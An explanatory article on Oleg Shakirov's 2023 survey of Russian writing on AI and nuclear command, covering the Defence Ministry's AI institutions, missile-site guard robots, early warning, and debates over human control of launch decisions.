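# Oleg Shakirov on Russian military AI and the Ministry of Defence's programmes

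## Who Oleg Shakirov is and what his account rests on

Oleg Shakirov is a Russian researcher of international cyber policy and arms control. In November 2023 he published a survey of what Russian officers, officials and scholars write about artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. In it he also traced how the Russian Ministry of Defence organised its work on AI. The ministry has announced large ambitions but disclosed little about results. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu approved its main policy document, a concept for weapons that use AI, in 2022, but it remains unpublished. Outsiders therefore rely a good deal on Russian military journals and generals' public remarks, most of which are in Russian. Shakirov's survey is an English-language guide to that material.

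### Career and publications

Shakirov graduated from South Ural State University in 2010 and earned a master's degree from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in 2015. From 2016 to 2019 he worked on foreign policy and security at the Center for Strategic Research, a Moscow think tank, according to PIR Center's *Shakirov, Oleg I* (2021). By August 2021 he was a consultant at PIR Center, a Moscow institute that works on international security, and an analyst at the information-security company SearchInform. His interests then were European security, conventional arms control and the effect of digital technology on both. The European Leadership Network's author profile, *Oleg Shakirov*, also lists research at the Center for Advanced Governance in Moscow, work at the Russian Diplomatic Academy, and a term as a visiting scholar at Tufts University's Fletcher School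 in autumn 2022.

He is now a doctoral student at SAIS, according to that profile and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Oleg Shakirov*, both undated. The Fletcher School still called him a visiting scholar above a 2025 post. His biographies mention no military service or engineering work. He specialises in arms control and cyber policy, and reads Russian military writing from outside the institutions that produce it.

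He has published one substantial text on military AI, the 2023 paper. The European Leadership Network lists only one other work by him, a policy brief on conventional arms control in the Baltics. His Russian-language website has a large table of hacking groups that attack Russia, *Кто работает по ру* (roughly, "Who targets .ru"), which he compiled from security companies' reports and last extended on 3 November 2026. Most of the talks and posts that the Fletcher School lists for him are also about cyber issues. The rest of his writing on military AI is a handful of short posts on the social network Bluesky. In October 2025 Shakirov (2025) shared news of a draft United Nations resolution on human control over AI in nuclear command, without giving his own view, and three days later commented briefly on drone warfare and Russia's lag in computing power.

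One longer text by Shakirov, *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* (2025), deals with military technology but not AI. It describes a cyber attack on Russian Hackers for the Front, a volunteer group that distributes modified control software, called "1001", for Chinese-made DJI drones. The software hides a drone from certain detection equipment, lifts the manufacturer's limits on height, distance and no-fly zones, and allows flight without satellite navigation. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, quoted Shakirov on the attack as an independent expert.

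The post also shows how he handles a claim that outsiders can't check. The group had claimed to have converted more than 90,000 drones by August 2024, and Sam Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, had objected that no one could verify the number. Shakirov replied that the group's later totals, 100,000 in mid-August 2024 and 200,000 in early March 2025, imply about 500 drones a day. Spread across more than 400 service centres, that is only one or two a day each, so he thought the figures "not far-fetched". His calculation shows that the claim is possible but doesn't confirm it, because the totals come from the group itself, and Shakirov accordingly wrote of what the group "claimed". Much of the material in his 2023 paper needs the same care.

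### How the 2023 paper came about

*Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) is one of four bibliographies that the European Leadership Network (ELN) commissioned from non-governmental experts, on Chinese, French, Russian and British perspectives. The ELN is a non-governmental organisation that brings together some 300 past, present and future European leaders. The bibliographies are part of a project on AI and strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. The project deals with the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

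The United States, the fifth of them, has no bibliography in the set, but Alice Saltini's companion report on all five, *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* (2023), covers it. The US State Department's arms control bureau supported Saltini's research, according to the full text of the report from the European Leadership Network (ELN). This does not establish who paid for the bibliographies. ELN attributes the opinions in the Russian paper to its author alone.

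In his 38-page bibliography, Shakirov arranged Russian publications by subject, summarised their arguments and translated passages from them. He relied mainly on Russian military journals for the sections on early warning, the command of nuclear forces and those forces' auxiliary functions (supply, repair, guarding and other support work that does not involve launch decisions). For strategic stability and arms control, he used international relations journals. He added remarks by practitioners and policymakers where they were useful.

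Military writers concentrate on technical and operational problems, while scholars of international relations look at the same problems through diplomacy and politics. ELN says the two communities "only occasionally overlap". An engineer's article on processing radar signals and a diplomat's article on crisis stability appear a few pages apart in the survey, but the two groups were mostly not responding to each other. Where they agree, they may not have reached that agreement through debate, and a worry common among the diplomats may not have reached the people who write technical requirements.

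### What a survey of writings can establish

The paper is good evidence of what Russian specialists publicly propose, which problems they think AI could solve, and where they want a human to remain in charge. This is valuable because some of these specialists hold posts from which they can influence research. Vasily Burenok, for example, headed the 46th Central Research Institute, which the ministry named its lead organisation for military AI research in 2021. He concluded that creating AI systems was becoming "one of the main venues for scientific and technological progress" (as translated in Shakirov 2023). Because of his position, this is also some evidence of the ministry's priorities.

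It doesn't show whether any particular system works. Another article that Shakirov quotes presents a model for diagnosing faults in equipment, built "with the aim of subsequent usage" on weapons of the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental nuclear missiles. That phrase describes an intention. Before a missile regiment could rely on such a model, the model would have to be tested, bought and installed, and troops trained to use it. The article is no evidence that any of this happened. Even where an author reports that a method saves time, the figure may come from a calculation rather than from a unit in the field.

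Remarks by serving commanders about equipment they already operate carry more weight on this point, because they concern practice. But these commanders are describing their own service in public and have every reason to present it as both modern and safe. Their remarks would need a second source, such as a contract, film of an exercise or wreckage from the battlefield, to count as proof of capability, and for nuclear forces a second source rarely exists.

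Secrecy also limits what the survey can show. A subject may be missing from open journals because nobody works on it or because nobody is allowed to write about it, and readers can't tell which from the journals alone. For example, Shakirov could report that Shoigu approved the 2022 concept, but not what it requires. The paper's coverage also ends in November 2023, so readers need other sources for the three years of war in Ukraine since then.

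Shakirov's remit was nuclear weapons, and he described the ministry's institutions as background, so his paper cannot serve as a full inventory of Russian military AI, and he did not present it as one. *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk, 2023), a study for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg, covers Russian defence AI as a whole.

Most of the opinions in a bibliography belong to the people it cites. The sentence about scientific progress is Burenok's, and Shakirov's quoting it does not mean he agrees with it. Shakirov's own judgements show in how he chose and arranged the material and, most openly, in his recommendations to the five nuclear powers.

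### The Soviet background

Shakirov's account begins well before the present wave of interest. The most detailed version of this history outside the paper is an unsigned study summary on Knowt, a site for students' notes, so the details here are second-hand. According to the summary, Soviet work on neural networks and their defence uses intensified in the early 1960s because the military wanted it. A neural network is a program or circuit made of many simple connected units, which learns a task by adjusting the strengths of the connections from example to example. In 1962 the Scientific Research Institute of Physical Problems opened in Zelenograd, the Soviet electronics centre near Moscow. Under the physicist Vitaly Stafeyev, it studied neural networks for missile defence, where radar operators have minutes at most to tell an incoming warhead from everything else in the sky.

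The second landmark is *Cybernetics and Warfare*, a book by the colonel-engineer Viktor Bokarev that the Soviet Ministry of Defence published in 1969. Cybernetics was the science of control and communication in machines and living things, and in the Soviet Union the term covered much of what people now call AI. Bokarev asked whether a machine could model the human psyche. He concluded that artificial reasoning was feasible in the future, though there were many obstacles, and he examined how people and machines would work together in war. Russian officers who write about nuclear command still argue over which tasks a machine may take and which must stay with the crew on duty.

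Forty years later, the Strategic Missile Forces had their own definition. Their 2009 encyclopedia describes AI in military affairs as a field of research into models, systems and devices that "simulate human intellectual activity" in warfare, meaning that they take in various kinds of information and reason logically about it. According to the same summary, the force was already using decision support systems, onboard control systems in weapons, and expert systems (programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists' knowledge), all of which it counted as AI.

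In 2009, deep learning, which trains large, many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had not yet transformed image and speech recognition. An expert system of that period might follow a few hundred hand-written rules and learn nothing. So a Russian officer may be correct in saying that the missile forces have long used AI, but be referring to a much older kind of software than a reader in the 2020s would imagine. The articles do not always make clear which technique the author means.

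The institute in Zelenograd and Bokarev's book show that Soviet officers took the idea seriously and that the ministry was willing to pay for research and publish the results. This early start does not prove later strength, and the history gives no evidence on whether any designs, staff or methods passed from the laboratories of the 1960s to the programmes of the 2020s.

### Military AI, autonomy and decision support

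Shakirov's first recommendation is that the nuclear powers compile a glossary of AI terms, because the lack of a common language complicates discussion within states as well as between them. Three terms need defining first.

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks that normally need human perception or judgement, such as recognising targets or proposing decisions. The 2009 encyclopedia defined a field of research, whereas this definition covers working software built with any technique, including rule-based expert systems and modern neural networks.

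Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigation or target selection, without a person directing each step. It applies to individual tasks, so a drone that keeps its own course while a remote pilot chooses its targets is autonomous only in navigation. Autonomy does not require AI, since a cruise missile can follow a stored route by fixed calculation. AI can also have almost no autonomy, as with a program that marks vehicles on an aerial photograph for an analyst to check.

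Decision support is software that gathers data and suggests options to a commander, who formally makes the decision. The commander's actual control depends on how much time and information they have. An officer with two minutes and a single option on the screen has little basis for overruling it, unlike one with an hour and access to the raw data. Missile warning is the hardest case because the missiles' flight time limits how long the commander has to decide.

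By these definitions, the "1001" drone software is not military AI, because it removes restrictions from commercial drones without recognising or proposing anything. Yet by the volunteers' own count, it had been installed on 250,000 drones by the end of May 2025.

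## How the Ministry of Defence organised its AI work

In Shakirov's account, the Ministry of Defence built its AI organisation between 2018 and 2022, after President Vladimir Putin and Sergei Shoigu took up the subject. Putin said in September 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. According to the summary of the European Leadership Network paper, the ministry held its first AI conference, "Artificial Intelligence: Problems and ways to solve them", in 2018. The same year it launched Era, its research campus at Anapa. It named the 46th Institute its lead organisation for military AI research in 2021. In 2022 it created an AI department, and Shoigu approved the concept for weapons that use AI.

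The known tasks of these bodies suggest a division of labour, though this is an inference. Era experiments and builds prototypes, the 46th Institute studies which weapons the ministry should develop, and the department handles standards, training and approved technologies. The concept presumably sets the direction for all of them. Each step produced an office, a duty or a document, but there is much less evidence on whether any of them led to a system that troops use.

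### Era

Shoigu approved the plan for Era in December 2017, and on 25 June 2018 Putin signed Decree No. 364, which set out Era's goals, as Nikolsky reported in *With Era Technolopolis, Russia puts the focus on futuristic research* (2018). The site is a former ministry resort of 17 hectares. Era was to have a research cluster for experiments and simulation, an education cluster for service personnel and students, and a production cluster for prototypes. The first part was due to open in September 2018 and the whole campus in 2020.

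Colonel Fyodor Dedus, whom the ministry chose to run Era, said its main purpose was to speed up the development of military technology. In Russia this took five to ten years, long enough for advances in computing to make a system obsolete before it was ready. Era was meant to cut this to three years at most.

The ministry runs the campus but wanted civilian partners. Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre, became the campus's head of research. The Advanced Research Foundation, which Russia set up in 2013 to imitate the American defence research agency DARPA, planned to run some of its projects there. In August 2018, Innopolis University, which specialises in computing, agreed to joint research and experiments, as Tatarstan's Ministry of Digital Development announced in *The University of Innopolis signs an agreement with Military innovative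 Technopolis ERA* (2018).

The ministry planned about 2,000 skilled jobs, half of them for researchers. It also assigned Era four "scientific companies", units in which university-educated conscripts do research during their service. Nikolsky puts each company at 198 conscripts, or nearly 800 in all, whereas Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Scientists in Military Uniforms* (2018) gives about 200 for all four.

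Civilian researchers were offered low basic pay of 21,000 to 37,000 roubles a month (then worth $350 to $600). A bonus for covering vacant posts could raise this to $1,150 or more, but only while many posts stayed empty. Riddle's *Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Army* describes similarly low salaries in military computing and presents the scientific companies as a partial remedy for the resulting shortage of mathematicians and developers.

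About 2,000 conscripts had served in the twelve earlier scientific companies by 2018, and the ministry credited them with more than 127 patents and over 700 models, programs and algorithms. But soldiers' social media posts, which Nikolsky also consulted, describe hours lost to commuting, updating obsolete software and working as event staff at the ministry's arms fair. The ministry's totals do not show how many of the programs military units later used.

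AI was only one of Era's research areas. In March 2018 Dedus listed it alongside telecommunications, robotics, supercomputers, pattern recognition, nanotechnology and bioengineering, among others, as Bendett reported in *Russia Wants to Build a Whole City for Developing Weapons* (2018). The study summary of Shakirov's paper appears to count eight priority areas. In July 2018 Major General Roman Kordyukov, then acting head of the ministry's department for research and advanced technologies, named four. These did not include AI, although it would probably play a part in two of them, automated control systems and robotics. Era's 18 planned laboratories and 2,000 staff are therefore a poor measure of the ministry's effort in AI.

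Few details of Era's AI projects are public. At the Army-2021 arms fair, Era showed work done with its partners on AI, information processing and biotechnical systems, and a deputy minister gave the partners awards. Aviation & Defence Universe (2021) reported the ceremony but did not describe the exhibits. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) reports that the ministry and the Kurchatov Institute founded a peer-reviewed journal to publish Era's results. A recruitment leaflet of March 2023, ERA Technopolis' *8 НАУЧНАЯ РОТА ВИТ «ЭРА»* ("8th Scientific Company, Era"), offers conscripts work on Russian-made hardware and software and on simulating the actions of forces and new weapons.

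Several analysts doubted from the start that Era would achieve much. Bendett compared it with Skolkovo, the technology centre the government launched outside Moscow in 2010, which never produced the promised breakthroughs. He thought the ministry's direct oversight of Era might make a difference, though.

Nikolsky and Eurasia Daily Monitor both compared Era to a *sharashka*, a Soviet laboratory staffed by imprisoned scientists. Nikolsky was concerned about keeping staff because, unlike prisoners, Era's best researchers can leave for private companies if the pay is poor, and Anapa is far from Russia's established research centres. Eurasia Daily Monitor argued that Era's researchers lack the fear that motivated prisoners and, because the ministry owns whatever they invent, cannot hope to profit from their work either. It added that officials narrow the research before it begins by specifying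 what they expect. Officials gave different accounts of whether Era would commercialise its projects. Nikolsky expected it to do so eventually, while Kordyukov said that this was not part of its task.

These were forecasts, written before Era had opened. It was still recruiting in 2023, but its status in 2025 and 2026 is unclear. Leonid Sokolov, a military analyst in Kyiv, did not mention Era in his January 2026 survey of Russian military AI, *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, though this does not mean it has closed. Era was supposed to produce new technology within three years. It has had time for two such cycles, but no AI system in service is publicly credited to it.

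### The 46th Institute and Burenok's argument

Fink (2021) writes in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* that the 46th Institute analyses how the ministry should develop and procure future weapons. By making the institute the lead organisation, the ministry put people who plan armaments in charge of AI research.

The institute's best-known writer on AI is Vasily Burenok, a major general in the reserve and president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. Shakirov calls him the institute's head in a paper extract hosted by Policy Commons, an online document library. Two years earlier, Fink called him a former head who had kept close ties with it. If Fink is right, Burenok's articles are good evidence of thinking around the institute but not of its official position.

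Burenok argues that integrating AI will determine how efficiently forces fight. He set out much of the reasoning in April 2021 in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's main journal. He complained that Russian journalists and officers call almost any programmed control system AI, and warned that this confusion could draw effort away from real AI, which is far harder to build. He defined AI as a computer's ability to make decisions from incomplete and varied information while the situation changes, and to learn as it does so, rewriting its own program if necessary. The rule-based expert systems that the Strategic Missile Forces counted as AI in 2009 would not meet this definition.

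An ordinary automated system follows algorithms written in advance. This can work for a weapon with a narrow task, but it works badly for commanding troops, because combat situations do not repeat and nobody can write an algorithm for every case. Automation had therefore only prepared information for commanders. Burenok expected large gains from software that could adapt, which would be able to identify targets, rank them and revise the plan as the battle changed.

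He also listed five unsolved problems:

- collecting and structuring knowledge about the political and military situation;
- modelling how people reason in combat;
- enabling people and machines to communicate in ordinary language, including when lives are at risk;
- planning operations from a constant flow of mixed data;
- enabling a system to learn and generalise while in use.

Large language models have since made it routine to talk to a computer, though commanders would need far more reliability under fire than an ordinary chatbot offers. The other problems directly affect the command of troops, where Burenok saw the greatest difficulty. In an earlier article with two colleagues, which Edmonds and colleagues cite, he noted that AI lacks the training data to find the inventive and risky solutions that a good commander might choose.

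His article ends by warning that a designer who lets a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is taking "a very risky path". Yet his definition of AI includes self-improvement, so the more fully the ministry achieved what he describes, the greater the danger he warns of. He does not say where the ministry should stop. His claim about combat efficiency is a forecast based on general reasoning, not battlefield results.

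### The case for mirroring American programmes

Russian authors in Shakirov's survey often describe military AI as an arms race between the United States and China. They argue that AI could give the United States military dominance, and that Russia must prevent this with "mirror measures", programmes that match the American ones. Puranen and Kukkola note in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (2025) that Putin similarly called AI a military priority in 2020 for countering American and NATO advantages.

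The argument depends heavily on what Russians believe their rivals intend. Edmonds and colleagues found a widespread belief in Russian military writing that weapons will inevitably become fully autonomous, and traced it to perceptions of American and Chinese aims. Burenok described several American programmes but avoided comparing them with Russian ones. Fink says such a comparison would be difficult because the countries concentrate on different capabilities.

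Cost is another objection to "mirror measures". Chatham House, the London policy institute, pointed out in 2021 that Russia spent far less on research than the United States or China. Between 2010 and 2018, American researchers published 58 times as many papers on machine learning as Russian researchers. Chatham House also found that the General Staff preferred asymmetric responses, such as jamming the communications a richer opponent depends on. If so, the term describes an argument in the journals better than it describes what the ministry can afford to do.

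### The AI department and the 2022 concept

The ministry announced in April 2021 that it would create a department for AI, and by Shakirov's account it did so the following year. The department's head, Vasily Yelistratov, spoke of a register of AI technologies that the ministry would recommend for state defence orders, according to TASS's *Control, communications system of Russian Armed Forces to be enhanced with AI* (2023). Another member of the department told TASS, the state news agency, that the ministry was constantly testing AI on Russian-made electronics, but he gave no results.

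On 15 June 2023 the department convened representatives of more than thirty defence companies, ministry research and teaching organisations, and military commands. According to the Institute for the Development of the Information Society (2023), whose board chairman spoke on standards, they discussed national standards for naming and classifying AI systems, and changes to degree courses and retraining for military specialists. The lack of agreed terms was a difficulty. Two years earlier, Edmonds and colleagues had found that the Russian military had no clear official definitions of autonomy and no evident line between autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

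The participants also discussed why the forces needed a Russian decision support system for use in armed conflict. The department was still considering the system's method, technology and software nearly sixteen months into the full-scale war in Ukraine. The participants made proposals on modelling, training and regulation.

The concept that Shoigu approved in 2022 is harder to assess, because outsiders have little more than its title. The title covers both the development and the use of AI weapons, so the concept concerns commanders as well as engineers and buyers. It also has more authority than any article in *Military Thought*, because the minister approved it and officials have to plan by it. But the title does not show how much human control over a strike the concept requires, which weapons it favours or how much funding it has.

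Puranen and Kukkola cite Shakirov's paper for the concept's adoption, so their article does not independently confirm it. They present the concept as a result of Putin's demands and of a 2021 decision to make AI a priority of the state armaments programme, the long-term plan for buying weapons. This is plausible, but the text that might settle it is secret. They also warn that debates among military scholars do not fully match the ministry's preparations. They write that the ministry kept planning for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence through the 2010s and 2020s.

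### Official aims since 2023

In January 2023 Shoigu said that the ministry would actively use AI to improve command and communications that year. Andrei Belousov, who replaced him in May 2024, told the ministry's year-end meeting on 17 December 2025 that AI needed "particular attention" because it would make operations more effective and help commanders at all levels decide efficiently. He added that deliveries of unmanned systems with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation had begun in 2025 and would grow exponentially in 2026, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention*.

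Unlike Shoigu's remark, this claim is about equipment that troops have received, but it is still only a minister's claim. The agency's report gives no quantities and doesn't name the developers, so it is not evidence that Era, the 46th Institute or the AI department produced the systems.

A month earlier, Putin had called critical dependence on foreign AI unacceptable and ordered that a national AI headquarters be created. In December Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced that the government had drafted a proposal for it. According to Sokolov, the headquarters would direct and monitor the use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, across all industries and regions. It would therefore be separate from the ministry and have a much wider remit. The government had already founded an AI headquarters in 2023, attached to the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, and Sokolov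 found it unclear what would happen to the existing one. According to its own website, Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI.

In November 2025 the ministry held its first "All-Army AI Festival" for cadets at a military school in Tver. In late December the government finalised an armaments programme for 2027–2036, under which AI would be used in nuclear forces, air defence, command systems and unmanned systems, among other areas.

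The ministry was slow to gather the records that software needs to learn from combat. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the military first wrote a dense set of standards for its command networks, but these alone did not remove the deeper obstacles to connecting them. The military began systematically collecting data on unmanned operations and strike results only in 2025, three years after the ministry created its AI department.

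## AI in the nuclear forces

The Russian specialists in Shakirov's survey want to give AI a smaller role in tasks closer to a launch decision. They readily propose neural networks for supply, repair and guarding. They also want software to process radar signals, but they insist that people judge a warning and order a launch. Most of what they describe is still a proposal. One idea was tested on air conditioners, and the equipment that troops already use works mainly by remote control or conventional automation.

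### Supply and repair

In 2015 A.V. Isayev and three colleagues proposed a mathematical model of automated supply for units with truck-mounted intercontinental missiles. These launchers survive by moving around, so fuel and spare parts have to follow them, even in wartime. According to the study summary of the European Leadership Network paper, the proposal came from the Peter the Great Military Academy, which trains missile officers, and promised these savings:

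| Stage | Time falls by a factor of | One hour would become |
|---|---|---|
| Whole management cycle | 1.9 | about 32 minutes |
| Processing information | 2.8 (average) | about 21 minutes |
| Making the decision | 1.3 | about 46 minutes |

These figures are the authors' estimates for a system they were proposing, not measurements from a missile regiment, and they come only from the summary. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute of international relations, describes the same model in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council and cites the Russian original. He mentions better control, steadier communications and less information to transmit, but doesn't say how large the improvements are.

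If the estimates are right, software helps most with gathering and sorting data and least with the officer's decision. The authors also expected it to double the chance of an order getting through under nuclear attack or jamming, so they must have assumed that at least half of such orders would otherwise fail. Stefanovich counts the model as AI, although a program that doesn't learn could fit his description. Burenok, who defines AI more narrowly, might well have disagreed.

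A 2018 model by O.V. Gaivoronsky and two colleagues uses a neural network to predict a component's remaining working life from measurable signs of its condition. The parts of a complex machine wear out at different rates, so the model first has to determine how much weight to give each sign. Crews could then replace a part shortly before it failed. This would suit the Strategic Missile Forces, which have repeatedly extended the service lives of old missiles.

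A full-scale experiment confirmed that the model worked, but on air-conditioning equipment. Air conditioners run for long hours and break down fairly often, whereas a missile may stand ready for years, so a network for missiles would have fewer failures to learn from. Shakirov and Stefanovich are not independent sources on the model, because a passage about it in an extract from the European Leadership Network paper matches Stefanovich's English article word for word.

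In 2021 two other authors, Matvienko and Uvarov, identified eight classes of task for AI in the missile forces:

- managing communication networks, for example by finding the best routes for traffic;
- protecting the information in automated systems;
- designing security systems and telecommunication networks;
- supporting decisions in daily work and in combat;
- guarding fixed sites and the patrol routes of mobile launchers with drones and robots;
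- verifying people's identity from physical traits and analysing their behaviour;
- processing sensor signals to assess the reliability of weapons;
- entering data and recognising patterns.

This list describes possible uses rather than existing systems. It includes both support for combat decisions and routine work such as network design, although a mistake in the former could do far more harm. Stefanovich writes that elements of AI already support management decisions about the nuclear forces, but he names no system and starts from the missile forces' broad 2009 definition.

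### Robots that guard missile sites

Guard robots have gone further, moving from announcements to tests and then into service. In August 2014 Dmitry Andreyev, a ministry spokesman, said that robots would protect intercontinental missile sites by 2020, according to The Moscow Times' *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (2014). The 900-kilogram robot, which Andreyev called a "remote-controlled firing system", could carry a heavy machine gun at 45 kilometres an hour.

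Two years later the ministry reported that a stationary robot had passed military tests at Kozelsk, south of Moscow. It had cameras and radar to find intruders, and fired bullets and grenades up to 400 metres under an operator's control, according to Army Recognition's *Russian Strategic Missile Force has tested new armed silo robot* (2016). The ministry said the robot did well against simulated saboteurs. The same year the ministry announced field tests of a mobile robot, according to Army Recognition's *Russia to start field-testing its new mobile robot* (2016). By the time of Shakirov's paper, the missile division at Kozelsk was using remote-controlled firing systems.

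Mobile missile units have the Typhoon-M, a crewed vehicle that searches for sabotage teams with radar and optical sensors. It also carries a small drone. According to The War Zone, the crew must get out to launch the drone from a rail, which takes about ten minutes to set up.

Dym-2 ("Smoke-2") protects launch sites for Yars, an intercontinental missile, and Avangard, a hypersonic glide weapon. www1.ru's *80-barrel machine gun complex for RSF positions protection* (2026) describes footage of it that the war correspondent Alexander Rogatkin published. Each module rises from a concrete well and has 80 barrels in eight blocks of ten. It normally fires a block at a time and can hit people in body armour at up to 150 metres. Loudspeakers warn intruders, and recorders log the operator's actions.

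One operator can control up to 16 Dym-2 modules, or 1,280 barrels, which leaves little attention for each module. The study summary describes both autonomous and human-controlled operation, while www1.ru describes only remote control. "Autonomous" might mean that the module fires at a person without an order, or only that it scans the ground until something moves. Because neither source specifies which, Dym-2 is weak evidence of AI, though it is good evidence that a remote-controlled weapon is in service.

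Russia plans to defend the sites of Sarmat, a new heavy missile, with armed turrets that use neural networks to recognise people and objects. The turrets would also have to distinguish a saboteur from one of the site's own guards, perhaps at night and in the same uniform. A human operator can radio the patrol to check, but software would need some equivalent, such as an electronic tag, which an intruder could steal. Russian researchers are still working on neural networks that identify friend or foe.

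### What machines and people do in missile warning

Russian missile warning has relied on automation for decades. Ryabikhin (2019) explains how it works in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). Satellites with infrared sensors detect a launch about a minute before ground radars can, and the radars track the later part of the flight. Software then generates a warning message with a threat level, which it can change without waiting for a person. An operator reports through a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out, and can argue that the warning is an error and should go no further.

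The designers of the Oko warning satellites originally planned a visual channel through which an operator would evaluate the situation alongside the algorithm, but they later removed it. They reasoned that highly qualified experts had written the algorithm and others had checked it, whereas an operator had less training and might be swayed by emotion.

In 1983 Oko falsely reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), use the case to illustrate the danger of immature or poorly tested systems. Ryabikhin's list of causes of malfunction includes operator error, which the designers feared, but also natural phenomena and unfamiliar foreign missiles,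 which can mislead an algorithm. The sun's behaviour, for example, caused problems for the Russian software for some time, and nobody can foresee every case. He concludes that operators rarely need to make a decision, but that the process is impossible without them.

Sergey Suchkov, head of the Main Centre for Missile Attack Warning, has described how Russia detected a North Korean missile launch in March 2022. The radars and command posts registered it automatically. Staff then analysed the missile's parameters and made the final decision on whether the launch was genuine, as the European Leadership Network extract confirms. His account is evidence of actual practice, but Russia was not under attack at the time, and staff might have much less time for analysis if it were.

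Operators have even less time at the Don-2N radar, which serves Moscow's missile defence. The radar detects ballistic missiles, measures their position, analyses complex targets and guides interceptors, according to Military Review's *Our rocket, one might say, will hit a fly in space*. A complex target is a group of objects that may include both warheads and decoys. Don-2N can track more than 100 of these automatically, but operators must press the button to launch an interceptor. According to DefenceTalk, Major General Sergei Grabchuk, who commanded the missile defence forces, said the Moscow system would destroy incoming missiles in less than a minute. Operators have only part of that minute, so they can authorise or withhold fire but can hardly recheck the radar's analysis.

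Russian authors are still proposing modern AI for these systems, and neither Suchkov's account nor the description of Don-2N establishes that they already use it. Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argues that people can't keep up with the volume of radar images, and wants neural networks to process them. Stefanovich proposes that AI assess an attack's scale, source and possible intentions, and help prepare a response. It could work out the scale and source from trajectories, but it would have to infer the intentions, and a wrong inference could be disastrous.

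Yury Anoshko, head of the company Radio Technical and Information Systems, would let AI do the calculations and diagnose faults in radar stations. He says people must still make the decisions based on warning data, because a software error could have "irreversible consequences", and he cites the film *Terminator* as a warning.

### Automated, not automatic

Sergei Karakayev, who commanded the Strategic Missile Forces when Shakirov wrote, applies the same principle to launch orders, calling the system that delivers them automated but not automatic. In Russian military usage, an automated system needs a person to act at some point, while an automatic one runs by itself. Karakayev also rejects the idea that advances in AI will eliminate duty crews. Military scholars such as Igor Fazletdinov agree that AI, however advanced, should not exclude people from control of nuclear weapons.

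The human step is fairly clear in Kazbek, the main command system. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff hold its portable terminals, the "nuclear briefcases". Ryabikhin writes that missile command posts have permission to use nuclear weapons once they receive a code from at least two of the three.

Automation has changed how orders are transmitted. In 2015 the ministry said that a fourth-generation command system, which arrived with the Yars missile, made orders more likely to get through and let them travel farther, according to Interfax's *RVSN introduces fourth generation combat management system*. DefenceTalk reports that Karakayev said each system would have triple-redundant communications. Neither the ministry nor Karakayev mentioned AI. Ryabikhin expected a fifth generation to send orders directly to launchers and retarget modern missiles in flight.

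Direct transmission could reduce the number of officers who pass on an order. The system would still count as automated under Karakayev's definition, because people would have sent the codes. That definition requires someone to act, but it doesn't specify how many people must act or whether they could realistically refuse.

It also does not settle what a weapon does after launch. Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Putin presented in 2018, is autonomous once under way. Stefanovich thinks AI would be very useful in such a drone, but very dangerous if it got out of control or if several drones clashed with an adversary's.

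### Perimeter and the return of delegation

Perimeter, which Western media call the Dead Hand, is the backup for Kazbek. The Soviet Union introduced it in 1986 to ensure retaliation even if an attack destroyed the normal chain of command. Once Russia has decided to retaliate, command missiles take off and transmit launch orders by radio to the surviving nuclear missiles. Karakayev confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

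Who or what makes the decision is much less certain. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed reports that AI software monitors the situation through Perimeter's own sensors, but stresses that the system's capabilities are unknown. Perimeter's existence is consistent with two nearly opposite views of Russian automation. Theodore Postol, an American nuclear weapons specialist, told Standard in *The US anti-missile system would not intercept a single Russian nuclear warhead* that he thinks Russia has probably automated retaliation. Bendett, according to Fox News, takes Perimeter's survival to imply that Russia prefers semiautomatic systems to fully automated ones.

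Stefanovich writes that a person always remains part of the decision, and he treats launch by Perimeter alone as a theoretical possibility. But he considers fully automated retaliation technically feasible, and he writes that delegating authority to machines in advance "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates rapidly. Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them before they can respond have a reason to arrange the response beforehand, which is also the logic behind Perimeter.

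This is Stefanovich's forecast, which Shakirov reports in his survey. Conditions have since moved towards those Stefanovich described. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025) writes that the arms control system has collapsed and that technology has therefore become crucial to strategic stability. That makes his earlier warning more pressing, but it is not evidence that Russia has delegated anything.

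### How firm the consensus is

Su and colleagues cite Shakirov's survey and a paper by Bendett as evidence of a broad consensus among Russian experts that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, so they do not independently confirm his finding. Among governments, France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in a joint 2022 paper to keep people involved in nuclear decisions, and China affirmed the principle with the United States in 2024. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, found no similar statement from Russia. Karakayev's remarks describe how his service works but are not a national commitment.

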